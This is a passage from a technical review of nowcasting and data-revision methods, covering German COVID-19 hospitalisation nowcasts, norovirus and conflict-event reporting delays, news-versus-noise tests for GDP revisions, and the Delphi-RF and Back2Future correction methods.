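
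German leaders nevertheless tied restrictions to the first published values, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 hospitalisations per 100,000 people. At the national rate of completeness, a published value of 3 corresponded to a final value of 5 or 6. It corresponded to less than 4 in Bremen, where more than 75% of hospitalisations appeared on the same day, and to more than 6 in Saxony and Hamburg, where less than 50% did. The first published value had the legal advantage of being unambiguous, but the same threshold was much stricter in some states than in others.

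Most models had roughly 80% less error than the uncorrected series, as measured by the WIS. The best single model at the national level, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, had about 90% less. It used confirmed cases as well as preliminary hospitalisations and allowed for delays of up to 84 days. For the latest few days, an ensemble that averaged the teams' nowcasts did even better.

Teams had more difficulty with uncertainty. Almost all their intervals were too narrow, and most nowcasts were slightly too low because the teams had assumed maximum delays of around 40 days. The bias was hard to see in same-day nowcasts, which had wide intervals, but was clear in estimates for two weeks earlier. Only the Ilmenau model and, at some horizons, a simple model from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology came reasonably close to the right coverage. Both based their intervals on past nowcast errors.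 Their results are good evidence for this method, although Ilmenau's longer maximum delay also helped.

The ranking depended on the definition of "final". The hub treated the data version of 8 August 2022 as final, which gave the first reference date in the study 259 days to be revised and the last only 100. When Wolffram and colleagues counted only hospitalisations reported within 40 days, Ilmenau's advantage disappeared and the ensembles clearly led. Ilmenau's model had tended to overestimate the number of reports arriving within its maximum delay, which happened to offset the very late ones it ignored. A fixed lag is fairer to the models and makes their task clearer, but it may be the wrong target for a health ministry if a hospital stay reported three months after a positive test still matters.

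When Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the KIT model, they also found a bug in the code that estimated its uncertainty. The corrected version's WIS was 12% lower at the national level and 9% lower across age groups, so the hub's scores understate how well a simple chain ladder can do.

### Combining the nowcasts

After the plain average succeeded, *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* (Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a weighted average would do better. It used the hub's nowcasts, with a 40-day target and an 81-day evaluation period.

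They first tried to correct each model's habitual errors by rescaling the part it was predicting:

new quantile = current count + φ × (old quantile − current count).

If a hospital has reported 72 cases and the top of an interval is 160, a φ of 1.2 raises it to about 178. Each quantile gets its own φ, so an interval can widen at both ends. The software chooses the φ values that would have given the best scores over the previous weeks.

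The most recent outcomes are incomplete. Leaving out the last 40 days would discard the most relevant evidence, so Amaral and colleagues filled the gaps with the ensemble's latest median. Including these provisional values improved the scores of nearly all models. Accounting for the uncertainty in these values took much longer to run and made little difference.

Rescaling improved almost every individual model, but none of the rescaled models beat the plain average. Averaging the rescaled models gave a worse WIS than averaging the originals, perhaps because the correction made them too similar. Weighting models by their past scores brought at most a small gain, which the researchers did not consider meaningful, and more complicated weights did slightly worse at the national level. Weighting improved the coverage of the intervals, however. With a few months of data, there seems to be little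 reason to use anything more complicated than an average to improve the WIS, but weighting may still be worthwhile for users who need reliable intervals.

### What a simple method can and can't do

Johnson and colleagues also tested which chain ladder settings matter. The figures below are ratios of the WIS to that of the default settings on the German age-group data, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

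| Change to the default | Relative WIS |
|---|---|
| Separate estimates for each weekday | 0.93 |
| Twice as much past data | 0.94 |
| Only dates with complete reports | 1.04 |
| Half as much past data | 1.08 |
| National delays for every age group | 1.14 |

Most of the effects are modest. The default was also well calibrated, with 96% of outcomes inside its 95% intervals. But nobody had systematically archived the daily versions of the German reporting triangle, so the researchers had to use one cleaned up afterwards, and live performance might have been worse.

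A second test used norovirus cases in England, where official reports leave out the latest week because about 20% of a week's cases are reported after it ends. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An application of nowcasting methods*, compared several ways of estimating that week's cases during the winter of 2023/24. They tuned the models on October data and ran them each Sunday from 5 November to 10 March.

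The additive model expresses the log of the expected count as the sum of smooth curves for the specimen date and the delay, plus weekday effects. The structural time series model discards the incomplete week's counts and forecasts that week from the trend and weekly cycle. The simplest method repeats the previous week's counts and gives no uncertainty intervals.

| Method | Uses the incomplete counts | WIS | Mean error of the median | Coverage of 90% intervals |
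|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Yes | 2.29 | 3.39 | 89% |
| epinowcast | Yes | 3.03 | 4.07 | 88% |
| Structural time series | No | 4.57 | 7.18 | 90% |
| Previous week's counts | No | 7.73 | 7.73 | 7% |

The incomplete counts were clearly worth using. The time series model's median was hardly better than last week's number, and most of its advantage in the WIS came from having intervals at all. The additive model took about 10 seconds to run and epinowcast about 10 minutes, so in this case the more complex description of delays did not justify the extra time. An average of the additive, epinowcast and time series models had a WIS of 2.64, worse than the additive model alone.

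Johnson and colleagues added the chain ladder to this comparison. Its WIS was less than half that of repeating last week's counts, but epinowcast's WIS was 11% lower than the chain ladder's, and the additive model's was 35% lower. The chain ladder's 50% intervals were too wide, with coverage reported as 69% in one passage and 58% in another.

Estimating each weekday separately, which had helped in Germany, made the norovirus nowcasts worse. The WIS rose by 51% with 11 weeks of data and by 26% with up to 56 weeks. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the longer history included out-of-date delays, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the version with more history did better. Eleven Mondays are probably too few to estimate the reporting delays for Monday's cases. The evaluation covered only 19 Sundays in one winter, so the ranking of the better methods could change in another season.

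### When the delays change

Nowcasts are most likely to fail when reporting slows down, which often happens when people need them most. If busy laboratories in the example reported only 40% of Thursday's cases on the same day instead of 49.6%, the 72 reports would represent 180 cases, but the chain ladder would still estimate 145. Thursday's count alone cannot show whether cases have fallen or laboratories have slowed down.

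In Saxony in November 2021, hospitals had more patients than they could handle and fell behind with their reports. Most of the hub's models assumed that delays were the same as before, so their estimates were much too low. The organisers put a warning about the problem on their website.

Faster reporting causes errors too. McGough and colleagues used the final influenza counts to simulate a reporting system that sped up in weeks with many cases. The relative error of NobBS rose from 0.074 to 0.302, and that of Höhle and an der Heiden's approach rose from 0.062 to 0.621. The link between weeks in NobBS limited the increase in error but did not prevent it.

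A shorter training window lets a model adapt sooner but makes its estimates less stable. For dengue, windows of 12 weeks or more all gave relative errors between 0.60 and 0.66. With a five-week window the error was 7.38, because the model sometimes greatly overestimated how much the epidemic could change in a week. In the German data, results improved when the history was doubled and worsened when it was halved, so the evidence favours a fairly long window unless there is a known break in reporting.

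Holidays disrupt reporting more briefly. Offices reported less than usual over Easter 2022, and the German ensemble's estimates were considerably too low on the following Tuesday. A day later, the unusual delays led one model to produce an extremely wide interval for Lower Saxony. This widened the interval of the ensemble that used the mean of the models, but did not affect the one that used the median. Weekday effects cannot help much, because reporting on a holiday Monday differs from reporting on other Mondays. Modellers can add a holiday effect, but they have few past holidays from which to estimate it.

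The norovirus models failed similarly in the week ending 14 January 2024, which had no obvious holiday. Initial reports were unusually low that week, and both the additive model and epinowcast underestimated the final counts. The time series model was unaffected because it did not use that week's reports. Averaging it with the other two reduced the error, which is a reason to keep such a model in an ensemble even if it usually does worse.

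The Ilmenau model used case numbers, based on the assumption that a stable share of confirmed cases would end up in hospital. That share fell when the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta in January 2022, and the model's estimates became too high. The other models did not use case numbers and did not have this problem.

### Small counts, missing dates and downward corrections

When only a few early reports are available, chance has a large effect on the estimate. On average, 4% of dengue cases were reported in the first week, so each early report stands for about 25 eventual cases. In the weeks of 3 August 1998 and 16 August 2010, first-week reports in Puerto Rico jumped by 16 and 17 after ten quiet weeks. Multiplying by 25 would turn either jump into at least 400 extra cases, in a series that averaged 48 a week. NobBS greatly overestimated cases in both weeks and corrected the error a week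 later. Smoothing reduces such errors, but a model that smoothed enough to remove them would also miss the start of a real outbreak.

Using delays from a larger group reduces the noise, provided the groups report at similar speeds. In Germany, the average delay was 3.7 days for children under five and 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. Applying the national delays to the youngest group more than doubled its WIS, because those delays implied that many reports were still to come when most had already arrived.

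Some records never receive a reference date. In the 2011 outbreak, 169 of the 827 confirmed cases with the kidney complication had no hospitalisation date. If an analyst leaves these out, the nowcast can at best recover the eventual number of dated cases, which stays about 20% below the total however long the analyst waits.

The epinowcast package can include such records by estimating the share α(t) of cases from each day that will lack a date. The expected number of undated reports arriving on day t is then

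sum over all delays d of α(t − d) × λ(t − d) × p(d).

The software spreads the undated reports over the earlier days they probably came from. This works if dated and undated cases take equally long to report. An overstretched office might leave the date blank and also send the form late, and the estimate would then place some cases on the wrong days.

Downward corrections are a more basic problem, because most of these models treat every reported case as permanent. On 12 and 13 January 2022, officials in Bremen removed some hospitalisations that they had apparently recorded by mistake. Nowcasts made up to 11 January were well above the final values, because the models had added expected late reports to a count that was already too high, and their intervals could not extend below that count. Johnson and colleagues list downward revisions among the problems that remain unsolved for both simple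 and complex methods. Delphi-RF, the revision-forecasting method of Tang and colleagues, does allow for downward revisions.

### Conflict data: different delays in different places

Databases of political violence have the same gap at the end of the series. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED) publishes a new version every week, based on sources such as news media and local organisations. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) downloaded the database every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 to see when each African event first appeared. They needed their own copies because ACLED changes an event's timestamp whenever it edits the record.

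The first download contained 445 events for the week of 17 June 2024. By December, the count for that week had risen to 870, so almost half of the events had been missing from the first download. Across the study, more than half of events appeared within two weeks, but some took months.

Delays differed greatly between countries. In Sudan, reports were concentrated in the first five weeks. In Cameroon, relatively few events appeared that early, and the chance that a still-unreported event would be added peaked at around 13 weeks for most event types. Razakason and colleagues also found that, compared with closed autocracies, the weekly reporting rate was about 19% higher in democracies and about 19% lower in electoral autocracies, after allowing for factors such as population and censorship. These are associations, and the researchers do not claim that a change of government would speed up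 reporting.

Reporting delays also depended on the type of event. Protests were added quickly, probably because organisers want publicity. Battles also seemed quick in the raw data, but they were among the slowest events once the model accounted for differences between countries. This may be because many of the recorded battles took place in countries with fast reporting. The pattern for riots depended on the country, as the chance that a still-unreported riot would be added fell over time in Sudan but rose in Cameroon.

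Events with more deaths generally appeared in the data sooner. Early data therefore probably contain too large a share of deadly events, and the average number of deaths per event may fall as less deadly ones are added. A nowcast that multiplied all event counts by one factor would correct the total but not the share of deadly events.

A single factor for all countries has the same weakness. Suppose two countries each have 100 events in a week, and a week later 80 have been reported in one and 20 in the other. Half of all events have been reported, so a common factor of two gives estimates of 160 and 40. The total is correct, but each country's estimate is off by 60. If fighting then moves to the country with slower reporting, the total will be too low as well.

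Old records added in bulk can be mistaken for ordinary backfill, as Iowa's misdated cases were. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events in South Sudan from a single source, all more than 40 weeks old. Razakason and colleagues removed the largest batches before estimating delays, but someone making a nowcast that week would first have had to recognise that the upload was not ordinary backfill.

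Razakason and colleagues describe the delays and leave nowcasting to later work. Their results suggest using separate models for each country and type of event, but Gambia had only ten recorded events in 2023. A model for such a country would have to use delays from other countries, and the difference in delays between Sudan and Cameroon shows how much the choice of country matters.

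## Predicting corrections that can raise or lower a number

Delay models rely on late reports adding to a count. A percentage such as test positivity can move either way, because late negative results lower it and late positive ones raise it. If a health department has received 40% of a day's test results and 15% of those are positive, dividing the 15% by 0.4 to scale it up gives a meaningless 37.5%.

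A forecaster could instead estimate the final numerator and denominator separately and divide one by the other, but the uncertainty in the ratio is hard to work out. If both estimates are 20% too low, the ratio is right, but if the numerator is 20% too high and the denominator 20% too low, the ratio is 50% too high. An interval for the ratio therefore depends on how the two errors are related, which separate models do not estimate. Tang and colleagues add that Bayesian delay models usually assume a process that generates the counts, whereas revisions to fractions often reflect administrative habits and people's behaviour, which are hard to describe as such a process.

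Economic aggregates are even less like a simple count. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after the quarter ends. Clements and Galvão (2019) report in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* that 25% of the components in this estimate are extrapolated from past trends, compared with 23% in the second estimate and 13% in the third. Replacing an extrapolation with data can raise or lower the total.

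Corrections can even change a number's sign. Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, shows that the estimate of growth in US consumer spending for the second quarter of 1973 went from 0.8% in the first release to −1.3% in July 1982 and −0.2% in December 2003.

Ups and downs like these largely cancel out. Clements and Galvão cite a study of 18 countries, for most of which the average revision to quarterly growth was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the average absolute revision was 0.18 percentage points within five months and 0.40 within three years. Adding the average revision to each new figure would therefore achieve little, and a useful prediction has to identify which values will rise and which will fall.

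### News and noise

Whether corrections can be predicted depends on how the agency makes its first estimate. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, described two extremes. Under "noise", the agency publishes the final value plus a measurement error, which later data remove. Under "news", it publishes the best forecast the available data allow, and later data add information that nobody had at the time.

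Let y be the first release and y* the final value, so that the revision is y* − y.

| | News | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | y* = y + e, with e uncorrelated with y | y = y* + u, with u uncorrelated with y* |
| Revision | e | −u |
| The revision is correlated with | the final value | the first release |
| Which varies more | final values | first releases |
| Best estimate of the final value | the first release itself | the first release, moved towards its expected value |

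Under noise, a first release may be high because the economy grew quickly or because the error was positive. High releases therefore tend to come down and low ones to go up. In symbols,

Cov(y* − y, y) = Cov(−u, y* + u) = −Var(u).

Under news this covariance is zero. Two regressions test the two hypotheses:

y* − y = a + b × y + error (news implies a = b = 0)

y* − y = c + d × y* + error (noise implies c = d = 0).

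Only the first regression can help to adjust a new release, because the second needs the final value. If there are revisions, at most one of the news and noise hypotheses can be true, and both may be false. Hecq, Jacobs and Stamatogiannis (2016), in *Testing for News and Noise in Non-Stationary Time Series*, note that both are especially likely to be false when the constants differ from zero, as they would if an agency's first figures were always too low. With few observations, the tests may reject neither hypothesis.

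Suppose growth averages 2%, final values have a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1. The slope b is then −1 ÷ (3 + 1), or −0.25. A first release of 6% is four points above average, so the expected revision is −1 point and the best estimate is 5%.

A forecaster who already had a prediction for the quarter can do better. Clements and Galvão give the formula

estimate = m + γ × (y − m), with γ = Var(v) ÷ [Var(v) + Var(u)],

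where m is the model's prediction before the release and v is the part of the final value that the model could not predict. If m is 3% and v has a variance of 1, then γ is 0.5 and the estimate is 4.5%. The better the model, the less weight a noisy release deserves. Under pure news the best estimate would remain 6%, because the agency would already have used whatever the model knew.

Croushore shows how an agency might do this. Suppose its incomplete sample implies GDP growth of 1.2%. Employment has grown by 1.5% and productivity recently by 1.0%, which together imply growth of 2.5%, while income data imply 0.8%. If past data show that the three estimates should be weighted equally, the agency should publish their average, 1.5%. Publishing 1.2% would follow the sample more closely, but outsiders could then partly predict the revision.

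Mankiw and Shapiro tested these ideas on US gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP, for 1976 to 1982. They compared estimates made between 15 days before and 75 days after the end of each quarter with the figures available in February 1985. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones, as expected if revisions are news. Revisions had no significant correlation with earlier estimates, and neither interest rates nor stock returns helped to predict them. The exception was the revision between 45 and 75 days, which was small but upward on average. Mankiw and Shapiro warn that their sample of only 28 quarters limits the power of their tests.

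Revisions can be large even when they are unpredictable. Revisions to real growth between the estimate made 15 days after the quarter and the final one had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points at an annual rate. If the early estimate was zero growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would exceed 2%. A forecaster had no obvious way to improve the early estimate, but needed to put a wide interval around it.

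Earlier work by Mankiw, Shapiro and David Runkle had found the opposite for the US money supply, whose first releases behaved like noisy measurements. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the difference lay in how the agencies worked. BEA staff met to adjust their estimates before publication, while the Federal Reserve may have been reluctant to use its judgement on a quantity it was also trying to control.

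### How often revisions are predictable

Later studies covered more series and found more mixed results. Clements and Galvão describe one in which Clements compared the first and fifteenth estimates of 25 US variables from 1970 to 2007. Nine had news revisions, seven had noise revisions, and the other nine fitted neither label clearly.

Aruoba's *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved* (2008) gives stronger evidence against news. Aruoba found that revisions to major US macroeconomic variables did not average zero, so the first announcements were biased. The revisions were also large compared with the variables, and predictable from information available at the time of the announcement. This need not contradict the results for GNP, which came from a short period and a single aggregate. Mankiw and Shapiro point out that errors in the components may cancel in the total. A test that uses only the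 first release can also miss a revision that other series would have predicted.

Predicting a revision in real time is harder than finding a pattern afterwards. The usual regression estimates its coefficients from the whole sample, including revisions that had not yet happened when the early releases came out. Croushore lists only four studies that had forecast revisions using the data available at the time, covering US retail sales, Mexican industrial production, GDP in Japan and the United Kingdom, and the variables in Aruoba's study. Part of the bias that researchers find afterwards may come from changes in definition that nobody could have predicted.

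Agencies often update their seasonal factors once a year instead of continuously, which makes some small revisions predictable until the next update. Croushore considers these revisions too small to matter economically, since they must cancel out over the year. Revisions can stop being predictable once the agency learns of the pattern. After researchers found predictable revisions in US industrial production, the Federal Reserve changed its procedures and the pattern vanished, so a forecaster who kept applying the old correction would have made the data less accurate.

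Most economic values also go through many revisions. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) counts an average of 10.3 per observation for US GDP and 12.9 for payrolls. Forecasters can model several rounds together with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each release from the releases in earlier vintages. To include three annual rounds of revision, such a model needs 14 quarterly releases. Even with one lag, each of its 14 equations has 14 coefficients and a constant. Treating later revisions as news reduces the number of coefficients, because the best prediction of the next release is then the current one.

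For US output growth and inflation, such models predicted revised values more accurately than two earlier designs. But Clements and Galvão describe simulations in which even the model that generated the data beat simpler equations only when the sample was fairly large. That favours a simple correction unless the forecaster has a long record of consistent revisions.

### How Delphi-RF works

Daily health data provide many more revisions to learn from. Delphi-RF, the method of Tang and colleagues, fits a regression to them that requires no theory of why a number changes. It uses what the forecaster knows about a provisional value to predict quantiles for that value at a fixed later lag.

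The forecaster first chooses that target lag. Tang and colleagues compared past values at each lag with those after 300 days to find a lag by which most of the revision had happened. They capped the target lag at 60 days so that the training data would not be too old. The target is therefore slightly incomplete, since in most northeastern states the average number of COVID-19 claims reported by day 60 was about 90% of the number reported by day 300.

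The next step is to put the data on a log scale:

count: log(y + 1)

fraction: log(numerator + 1) − log(denominator + 1).

Adding 1 avoids the logarithm of zero. On this scale, a doubling is the same size whether a state has 10 cases or 10,000, and a downward revision is a negative change. For instance, a fall in positivity from 15% to 10% is a change of about −0.41.

The regression then predicts the log of the final value from these features:

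- the seven-day average of the latest reports;
- the latest averages for the dates one day and seven days earlier;
- how far those two averages have moved since their first release;
- whether the report date falls in the first week of a month;
- the type of weekday (Monday, weekend or other) of both the reference date and the report date.

Revisions for recent dates show whether reporting has been slower or faster than usual. If last Tuesday's positivity fell sharply after its first release, this Tuesday's may too. Coefficients can be positive or negative, so the prediction can be lower than the current value.

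For each quantile, the method fits a linear equation. It penalises errors unequally, which pulls the prediction towards the chosen quantile. For quantile τ the loss is

τ × (outcome − prediction) if the outcome is higher,

(1 − τ) × (prediction − outcome) if it is lower.

At τ = 0.9, predicting one unit too low adds nine times as much to the loss as predicting one unit too high. The total loss is smallest when about 90% of outcomes fall below the prediction. The software adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which reduces the less useful coefficients to zero and helps prevent overfitting. The paper's discussion mentions "quantile regression forests", which combine many decision trees, but the equations in its methods section are linear.

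The software fits separate equations for each place and each lag, because providers and reporting habits differ between places. For claims and antigen tests, which settle slowly, it also uses examples from neighbouring lags. The extra examples helped in the first day or two, but after one to two weeks they made little difference or even did harm.

Training uses a window of recent dates whose target values are already known. With a 60-day target lag and a 180-day window, the examples are between 60 and 240 days old. Tang and colleagues retrained the claims and antigen models only every 30 days, so the newest example could be almost 90 days old when a forecast was made.

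Within the window, examples that resemble the present receive more weight:

weight = exp(−γ × difference in level × difference in weekly trend),

with both differences on the log scale. At the standard setting of γ = 0.1, the weights barely differ. An example in which the level and the trend are each off by a factor of two still gets 95% of full weight. Because the formula multiplies the two differences, an example at the same level gets full weight even if cases were rising then and are falling now. This may explain why changing γ made little difference for most sources.

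### Accuracy by source and lag

Tang and colleagues compared Delphi-RF with the uncorrected seven-day average of the latest reports. The percentages below are relative errors that they converted from the weighted interval score (WIS).

| Source | Lag in days | Uncorrected | 180-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, COVID-19 share | 0 | 57% | 17% | 15% |
| Claims, COVID-19 count | 14 | about 20% | 13% | 11% |
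| Antigen tests, positivity | 0 | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| Massachusetts cases, count | 1 | 1,189% | 13% | 16% |

The figure of 1,189% describes an undercount, which can't be more than 100% too low. It exceeds 100% because the log scale measures how far the first figure has to rise to reach the final value. A first figure that is one-thirteenth of the final value has to grow by about 1,190%, although most people would call it 92% too low.

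The gains were largest in the first few days, when the uncorrected data were worst. For Massachusetts cases, the advantage was clear mainly at lags of less than four days. Insurance claims remained the hardest to correct. Even with Delphi-RF, their count had an error of 23–26% at first release.

An uncorrected figure is an easy baseline to beat when its error is large and regular. It also has no intervals, while the scoring gives Delphi-RF credit for a range of plausible values, so the fall from 57% to 15–17% probably overstates how much closer the median came to the truth. For fractions, a simple correction based on the average past revision would have been a more informative baseline, but the study does not include one.

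The researchers also removed periods with prolonged reporting problems from the claims and antigen data, such as months in which the number of records fell sharply. This makes sense for studying ordinary revisions, but a health department would still have needed estimates during those months, and its average error would probably have been higher.

For counts, Tang and colleagues also compared Delphi-RF with NobBS and epinowcast, the two Bayesian methods for reporting delays. On daily COVID-19 data, Delphi-RF was more accurate than NobBS and about as accurate as epinowcast. On weekly influenza-like illness data, it was the most accurate of the three at first release. Epinowcast was more accurate after three weeks, but by then every method had an error below 2.5%. On dengue data from Puerto Rico, Delphi-RF was competitive with both.

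The differences in speed were larger. The table gives seconds per place and report date on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Data | Delphi-RF, training | Delphi-RF, forecast | NobBS | epinowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts cases | 6.8 | 0.4 | 24 | 406 |
| Insurance claims | 23.7 | 0.8 | 96 | 2,387 |
| Dengue | 6.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 65 |
| Influenza-like illness | 2.0 | 0.1 | 6 | 18 |

Delphi-RF, including training, was roughly 9 to 97 times as fast as epinowcast, but only 1.2 to 3.9 times as fast as NobBS. Its advantage over NobBS is much greater on days when it can reuse equations it has already fitted. At these speeds, processing claims from 50 states one after another would take about 33 hours with epinowcast, 80 minutes with NobBS and 20 minutes with Delphi-RF, including training. An agency with one series might reasonably ignore the difference, but an agency with hundreds of daily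 series could not process them one after another with epinowcast.

### When Omicron changed the revisions

Between June 2021 and March 2022, Delphi-RF usually had an error below 15% a week after the reference date. Its accuracy fell during the Omicron wave, which the researchers date from November 2021 to February 2022. Record infections severely strained reporting systems, and revisions began to follow patterns absent from the training data.

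The target lag made the model slow to adapt. On 1 January 2022, a claims model with a 60-day target could be trained only on reference dates up to 2 November. Its inputs reflected the unusual changes in more recent values, but it had no complete examples of where those changes would lead. Weighting could not help much either, since no past period in the window resembled Omicron.

Early estimates of the share of claims related to COVID-19 were worst when the share was falling by at least 25% a week. Most of those dates were in the decline after Omicron, so the result may reflect that wave more than falling numbers in general. Errors were also large when the share was very low, partly because a small absolute error is then a large relative one.

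A longer training window did not solve the problem, as windows of 180 and 365 days had similar accuracy over the whole study. The longer window helped in some states when reporting was stable but added outdated examples when reporting changed. As future work, Tang and colleagues propose an alert that would detect unusual revisions in the first week or two and warn users that the forecasts may be unreliable.

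### Back2Future: learning from other series

Delphi-RF corrects each series from its own history. An earlier paper, *Back2Future* (Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash, 2021), introduced a neural network that also learns from revisions to other series. The network is meant to improve an existing forecast of future deaths, whereas Delphi-RF estimates the final version of a number already published.

Kamarthi and colleagues saved weekly versions of 21 COVID-19 signals for the 50 US states, including deaths, hospital admissions, mobility and survey responses. For half of the signals, the first value differed from the final one by at least 32% on average. The revisions followed five typical patterns, each of which occurred across many states and signals. A revision to hospital data in one state might therefore help predict a revision to another signal elsewhere.

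The software first links signals with similar revision histories. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, then reads those histories and passes information along the links. A second network reads the past forecasts of the model that needs correcting, together with the first and revised values of the outcome. The last stage combines both into a correction γ between −1 and 1:

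corrected forecast = (1 + γ) × original forecast.

If a model predicts 200 deaths and γ is −0.1, the corrected forecast is 180. The corrected forecast always stays between zero and twice the original. Kamarthi and colleagues chose this limit because the gap between the first and final values was larger than the final value for fewer than 0.6% of death counts.

They tested the method on five leading models from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using forecasts from January to June 2021. The table shows the reduction in mean absolute error.

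| Original forecast | Two weeks ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| GT-DC | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| YYG | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| CMU-TS | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| UMass-MB | 5.4% | 3.3% |

Every model improved, but only modestly, and several gains fall below the range of 6.65% to 11.24% given in the paper's abstract. Versions without revision histories usually made the forecasts worse, which suggests the histories contained useful information. Kamarthi and colleagues give February 2021 as the date of the final data, although the test continued until June. They do not explain this discrepancy, so it is unclear how much time the later outcomes had to settle.

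In a separate test, Back2Future reduced errors in forecasts of US GDP by 6–15%, using 25 economic indicators and their revisions since 2000. Economists had already been modelling revisions for decades, mostly with linear methods. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026), which presents a more recent neural approach, acknowledges that neither modelling revisions nor tracking both dates is new. A neural network therefore needs to beat the established economic methods as well as models that ignore revisions.

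Tang and colleagues criticise Back2Future because it requires too much computation, neglects the statistical properties of health data, focuses on counts and was not tested after the Delta variant arrived. The last objection is the most serious, because Delphi-RF had its greatest difficulty with a later change in reporting. The computation seems less of an obstacle, since training took about an hour for all states, although it required a graphics processor. Back2Future also produces a single number without an interval, which limits its use for decisions that depend on the risk of a bad outcome. Nobody can rank the two methods from these results, because they predict different things and Tang and colleagues did not test them side by side.

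### Corrections that no model can foresee

Both methods assume that future revisions will resemble past ones. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) likewise concludes that the practical value of a long revision history depends on whether the old revisions are still relevant. The assumption is reasonable for late records and annual seasonal updates, which recur under similar rules, but it fails when an agency changes what it measures.

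Mankiw and Shapiro give the example of BEA deciding to count homemakers' work in GNP. The decision would raise reported output in every past quarter, and a forecaster could not predict it or the size of its effect from earlier revisions. Mankiw and Shapiro avoided the problem by using figures that BEA had recalculated under consistent definitions. A forecaster working in real time would not have such figures until after the change.

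The date of a major revision may be public months ahead, but the date does not reveal the revision's size or direction. Forecasters can exclude the revision from the target by predicting the last value under the current definition. A user who needs the figure under the new definition should get a wider interval, based on past major revisions if there are enough of them. Correcting the forecast by the average of past revisions would be risky, because forecasters can learn little about the next change of definition from an earlier one.

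Changes of base year are easier to handle if growth is calculated from values in the same vintage. In the GDP data that Clements and Galvão reproduce, a major revision raised the whole series between the second- and third-quarter vintages of 2013. Dividing the first value for the second quarter by the previous vintage's value for the first quarter gives growth of 13.8%, whereas using the new vintage for both quarters gives 0.4%. *Forecasting in the Fog* reports a revision of 15.1 points to annual GDP growth and attributes it to a major update in 2023. A revision that large probably comes from mixing price bases. If so, it would also inflate the paper's estimate of how much GDP revisions typically vary.

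Hecq and colleagues use a statistical search to find such breaks in past data. They add a separate term for every date in one half of the sample and keep the significant ones, do the same for the other half, then test all the kept terms together. After allowing for the breaks, they found that revisions to US GNP were in general neither news nor noise, a different conclusion from the one they would have reached without this step. The search can stop past redefinitions from distorting the coefficients, but it cannot predict future ones.

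One-off audits and corrections of errors are equally hard to foresee. If a hospital has counted some patients twice, the revision depends on when somebody checks the records and what they find. Ordinary early revisions contain no sign of it. In July 1982, BEA lowered its figure for consumer spending growth in the second quarter of 1973 from −1.1% to −1.3% because of an error in the previous major revision.

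Kamarthi and colleagues describe an apparent exception. First counts of US deaths for a week in early June 2020 differed from the final values by 48%, and their model, Back2Future, moved the ensemble's forecasts as much as 74% closer to those values. But the researchers had tuned the model on data from June to August 2020, so this was not a test on unseen data.

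## What provisional data do to a forecast, and how to train for them

Most forecasting models start from the newest values, which are the most likely to be revised. Suppose a disease causes 100 hospital admissions every week, but the first report for the latest week shows only 90. The effect on the forecast depends on how the model uses that number.

### How an error in the newest value spreads

The table compares four simple rules. Each entry is the difference between the forecast a rule made from 90 and the one it would have made from 100.

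| Forecasting rule | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return towards the long-run average, keeping 90% of the gap each week | −9 | −8 | −7 |
| Repeat the latest value | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Extend a growth trend fitted to the last four weeks | −10 | −13 | −18 |
| Continue the latest week's growth rate | −19 | −27 | −41 |

The last rule does worst because it starts from a value that is too low and also treats the missing reports as a weekly decline of 10%. On a log scale, an error u in the newest value becomes (1 + h) × u at a horizon of h weeks. Fitting the trend to four weeks reduces this to (0.7 + 0.3h) × u, and a model that returns to an average reduces it to 0.9^h × u. Models that follow trends closely are therefore the most sensitive to incomplete data, and these are the models forecasters want at the start of an epidemic.

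Simulation models pass the error on in the same way. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that draws a plausible change from the latest week to the next, adds it to the latest value and starts the next draw from the result, so every simulated week depends on the value the simulation started from.

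### Influenza in the United States

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the weekly percentage of outpatient visits that are for influenza-like illness. The first figure usually appears on the Friday after the week ends, and the CDC revises it as more clinics report. Brooks and colleagues found that early versions are generally too low near the start of the season and too high near its end. Forecasts made in autumn may therefore put the peak too low and too late, and forecasts made in spring may put the end of the epidemic too late. A single correction for the whole season would not account for this change from too low to too high.

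Revisions can also undo events that seem to have happened. The CDC defines the start of a season as the first of at least three consecutive weeks above a baseline. If the baseline is 2.2% and the third week is first reported as 2.3%, a model that treats published values as fixed will give that start a probability of 1. A small revision that takes the third week below the baseline then makes the forecast completely wrong.

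Brooks and colleagues ran the same influenza model with final values, with the values available at the time, and with estimates of how those values would be revised. The test covered six seasons, nationally and in ten regions. Final values gave similar or better scores for every target and every week of the season. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They were larger for the start and peak of the season, mostly because estimating the revisions stopped the model from being nearly certain about events that later data reversed. Ordinary revisions to influenza data therefore seem to do limited damage to short-range forecasts and much more to forecasts that depend on crossing a threshold.

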